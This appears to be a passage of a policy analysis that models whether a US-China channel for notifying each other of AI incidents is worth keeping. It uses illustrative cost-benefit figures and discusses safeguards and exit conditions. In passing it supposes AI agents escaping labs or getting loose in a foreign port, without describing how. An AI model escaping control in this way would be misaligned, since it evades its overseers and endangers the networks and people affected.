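If *B* = 10, *b* = 2, *c* = 5 and *k* = 1, in arbitrary units per year, the channel is worth 10 with a sincere counterpart and −3 with an insincere one, before subtracting *k*. The left side is then 13*p* − 3, which exceeds 1 when *p* is above 4/13, or about 31%. With these values, Washington could think Beijing is probably insincere and still be right to keep the channel.

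The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. The calculation is mainly useful for showing which disagreements matter.

| Change to the starting numbers | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|
| none | 31% |
| the channel costs nothing to run (*k* = 0) | 23% |
| the other side ignores every notice if it is insincere (*b* = 0) | 40% |
| a sincere counterpart is worth half as much (*B* = 5) | 50% |
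| an insincere counterpart does twice the harm (*c* = 10) | 50% |
| safeguards cut the harm to 2 | 10% |
| safeguards cut the harm to 1 | 0% |

At *c* = 1, an insincere counterpart still leaves a gain of 1, which covers the running cost, and any chance that the counterpart is sincere adds to the expected gain. Low cost, which supporters usually cite first, matters less than it seems, because even a free channel needs a 23% chance of sincerity to be worth having if nothing limits the harm.

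The estimate of sincerity (*p*) should rise most when the other government reports an embarrassing incident that nobody else had found, and hardly at all after friendly words at a summit. A government may be sincere about some incidents and not others. Beijing and Washington both want to stop criminals from making biological weapons, so *p* should be higher for a notice about such an attempt than for one about an intrusion by an unknown agent.

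**The gain from a sincere counterpart (*B*)** depends on how many serious accidents cross the border and whether anyone can act on a notice. American companies have disclosed about ten break-ins and similar cases this year but have mostly not said where the victims were. If several were in China, *B* is larger than the public record suggests. But *B* is smaller if, as the Asia Society paper warns, agencies cannot evaluate models, because they would be less able to act on a notice.

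Weak testing by companies would also lower *B*. Only five of China's ten leading developers published safety evaluation results alongside any release in the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia cited in a column carried by Jewish World Review. A company that tests less is less likely to notice an escape, so even a sincere Chinese government might have little to report. American officials could easily mistake that silence for bad faith.

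**The gain from an insincere counterpart (*b*)** depends mostly on whether it reads notices and uses them, and drills would give some evidence of that. Washington also gains from what the replies reveal about Chinese institutions, which is Jeannette Chu's argument for talking, as Chow reported it. Beijing can learn about American institutions in the same way, which counts as a harm in the American calculation.

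**The harm (*c*)** would show up in specific events, such as an attack using a flaw described in a notice, a ministry delaying its defences because it believed a false account, or officials postponing a chip rule to protect the talks. The 16 November rule suggests that the harm from postponed rules is currently small.

**The running cost (*k*)** is the easiest to find out, because staffing and equipment appear in a budget. The budget leaves out senior officials' time, which would make up most of *k* if notices kept reaching ministers.

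Beijing has to do the same calculation with different numbers. The risk that Washington uses a Chinese notice to justify a ban might raise Beijing's *c* to 8, which lifts the break-even to 44%. But most known escapes came from American labs, so Beijing would probably receive more useful warnings than it sent. If that raised its *b* to 4, the break-even would fall to 36%. A channel can be worth having for one government and not the other, and Beijing's participation may depend on a safeguard that matters little to Washington.

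### Which safeguards are worth their cost

Some safeguards weaken honest notices as well as dishonest ones. To compare the safeguards, suppose the harm of 5 consists of 2.5 from false reassurance, 1.5 from leaked information and 1 from concessions and delayed controls. The cuts below are guesses.

| Safeguard | Cut in *c* | Cut in *B* |
|---|---|---|
| a notice gives no immunity, and the receiver always investigates for itself | 1.5 | 0 |
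| short notices, with details of unpatched flaws held back for a few days | 1 | 1 |
| different officials handle notices and trade | 0.5 | 0 |

Together they bring *c* down to 2 and *B* down to 9, and the break-even is 11%.

The no-immunity rule and the independent investigation should come first. A false accident claim does damage by getting the receiver to stop defending itself, and a receiver that keeps examining the port's logs loses little if the message was a lie. Honest governments also lose little under these rules, provided that reporting an accident never makes the response harsher.

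Short notices are a harder choice, because an honest government would want the omitted details to protect its other ports. Separating the officials has almost no drawbacks, because notices work without chip licences.

A safeguard that cuts *c* by *x* and *B* by *y* is worth having when (1 − *p*)*x* is greater than *py*. This means *y* must be less than *x* when *p* is 50%, less than a quarter of *x* when *p* is 80%, and less than four times *x* when *p* is 20%. Governments that trust each other should therefore accept some leakage in exchange for fuller notices.

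Officials who distrust the other side may want to go further and send only a time and an address, with no follow-up questions. Suppose this cut *c* to 1 and *B* to 5. The break-even would be 0%, but this channel would be worth more than the version with *c* = 2 and *B* = 9 only if *p* were below 20%. At *p* = 50%, it would gain 2 a year after costs, compared with 3.5 for the fuller version.

Very tight rules can also drive the other side away. Godek and Elmgren found that dialogues between the two countries last when both see practical or strategic value in them. If Beijing decided that the notices contained too little to be worth reading, *b* would fall to 0 and the break-even for the stripped-down channel would rise to 33%, slightly worse than having no safeguards.

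### When to narrow the channel or leave it

The calculation so far assumes that a government never reconsiders joining, but being able to leave makes joining safer. Suppose Washington commits to one year and will stay for four more unless it sees signs of bad faith. With the original numbers and no safeguards, the break-even is 8% if the signs expose every insincere counterpart in the first year, 21% if they expose half, and 31% if they expose none. A patient but insincere government would behave well during the trial, so a figure near 21% seems fairest. Kimmel's advice to begin with low-stakes information sharing and build up suits a trial year well, because it keeps the harm small while *p* is most uncertain.

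The signs have to be ones that an insincere government produces more often than an honest one. A single unanswered notice is weak evidence, and so is an angry press statement or a new trade restriction. These are better:

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| an attacker uses a flaw soon after a notice described it, and before anyone else knew of it | stop sending details of flaws |
| a notice misstates something that its sender must have known | act only on facts the port can check, and ask for logs |
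| the other government knew about several serious cross-border incidents and reported none | keep sending urgent warnings, but stop routine exchanges |
| the other government demands a concession before it will answer | refuse, and keep the desk staffed |
| a government's own officials delay a chip rule or a sanction to protect the channel | take the channel out of those officials' hands |
| its own investigators wait for a notice before defending a network | retrain them, and run a drill with a false notice |

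The last two failures are domestic and probably the easiest to miss. A government watching for the other side's bad faith may not notice that its own staff have started to rely on the channel.

Evidence that Beijing has misused a notice will rarely be conclusive. If an attacker exploits a flaw a week after Washington described it to Beijing, Chinese intelligence might have used the notice, or criminals might have found the flaw separately. Washington could stop sending such details after one suspicious case, because that step sacrifices little and is easy to reverse, but it should leave the channel only after a pattern of such cases.

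Leaving the channel should also require a reason why narrowing it won't work, namely that even the narrowest useful version would do more harm than good. That could happen if leaders kept trusting false accident claims against their specialists' advice, or if the other side had broken into the system that carries the notices and nobody could secure it. Receiving nothing from the other side is not enough, because Washington would want the channel back the first time an American AI agent got loose in a Chinese port, and a new one takes time to set up. Bessent was still describing this channel as a plan more than six weeks after the two governments announced it.

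A government that leaves should give the agreed notice and say what would bring it back, such as full logs from a disputed incident. If Washington cited a Chinese notice as grounds for banning a Chinese model, Beijing would be entitled to set similar terms. It could stop reporting its own incidents until Washington withdrew the ban or justified it with other evidence, while still receiving American notices.
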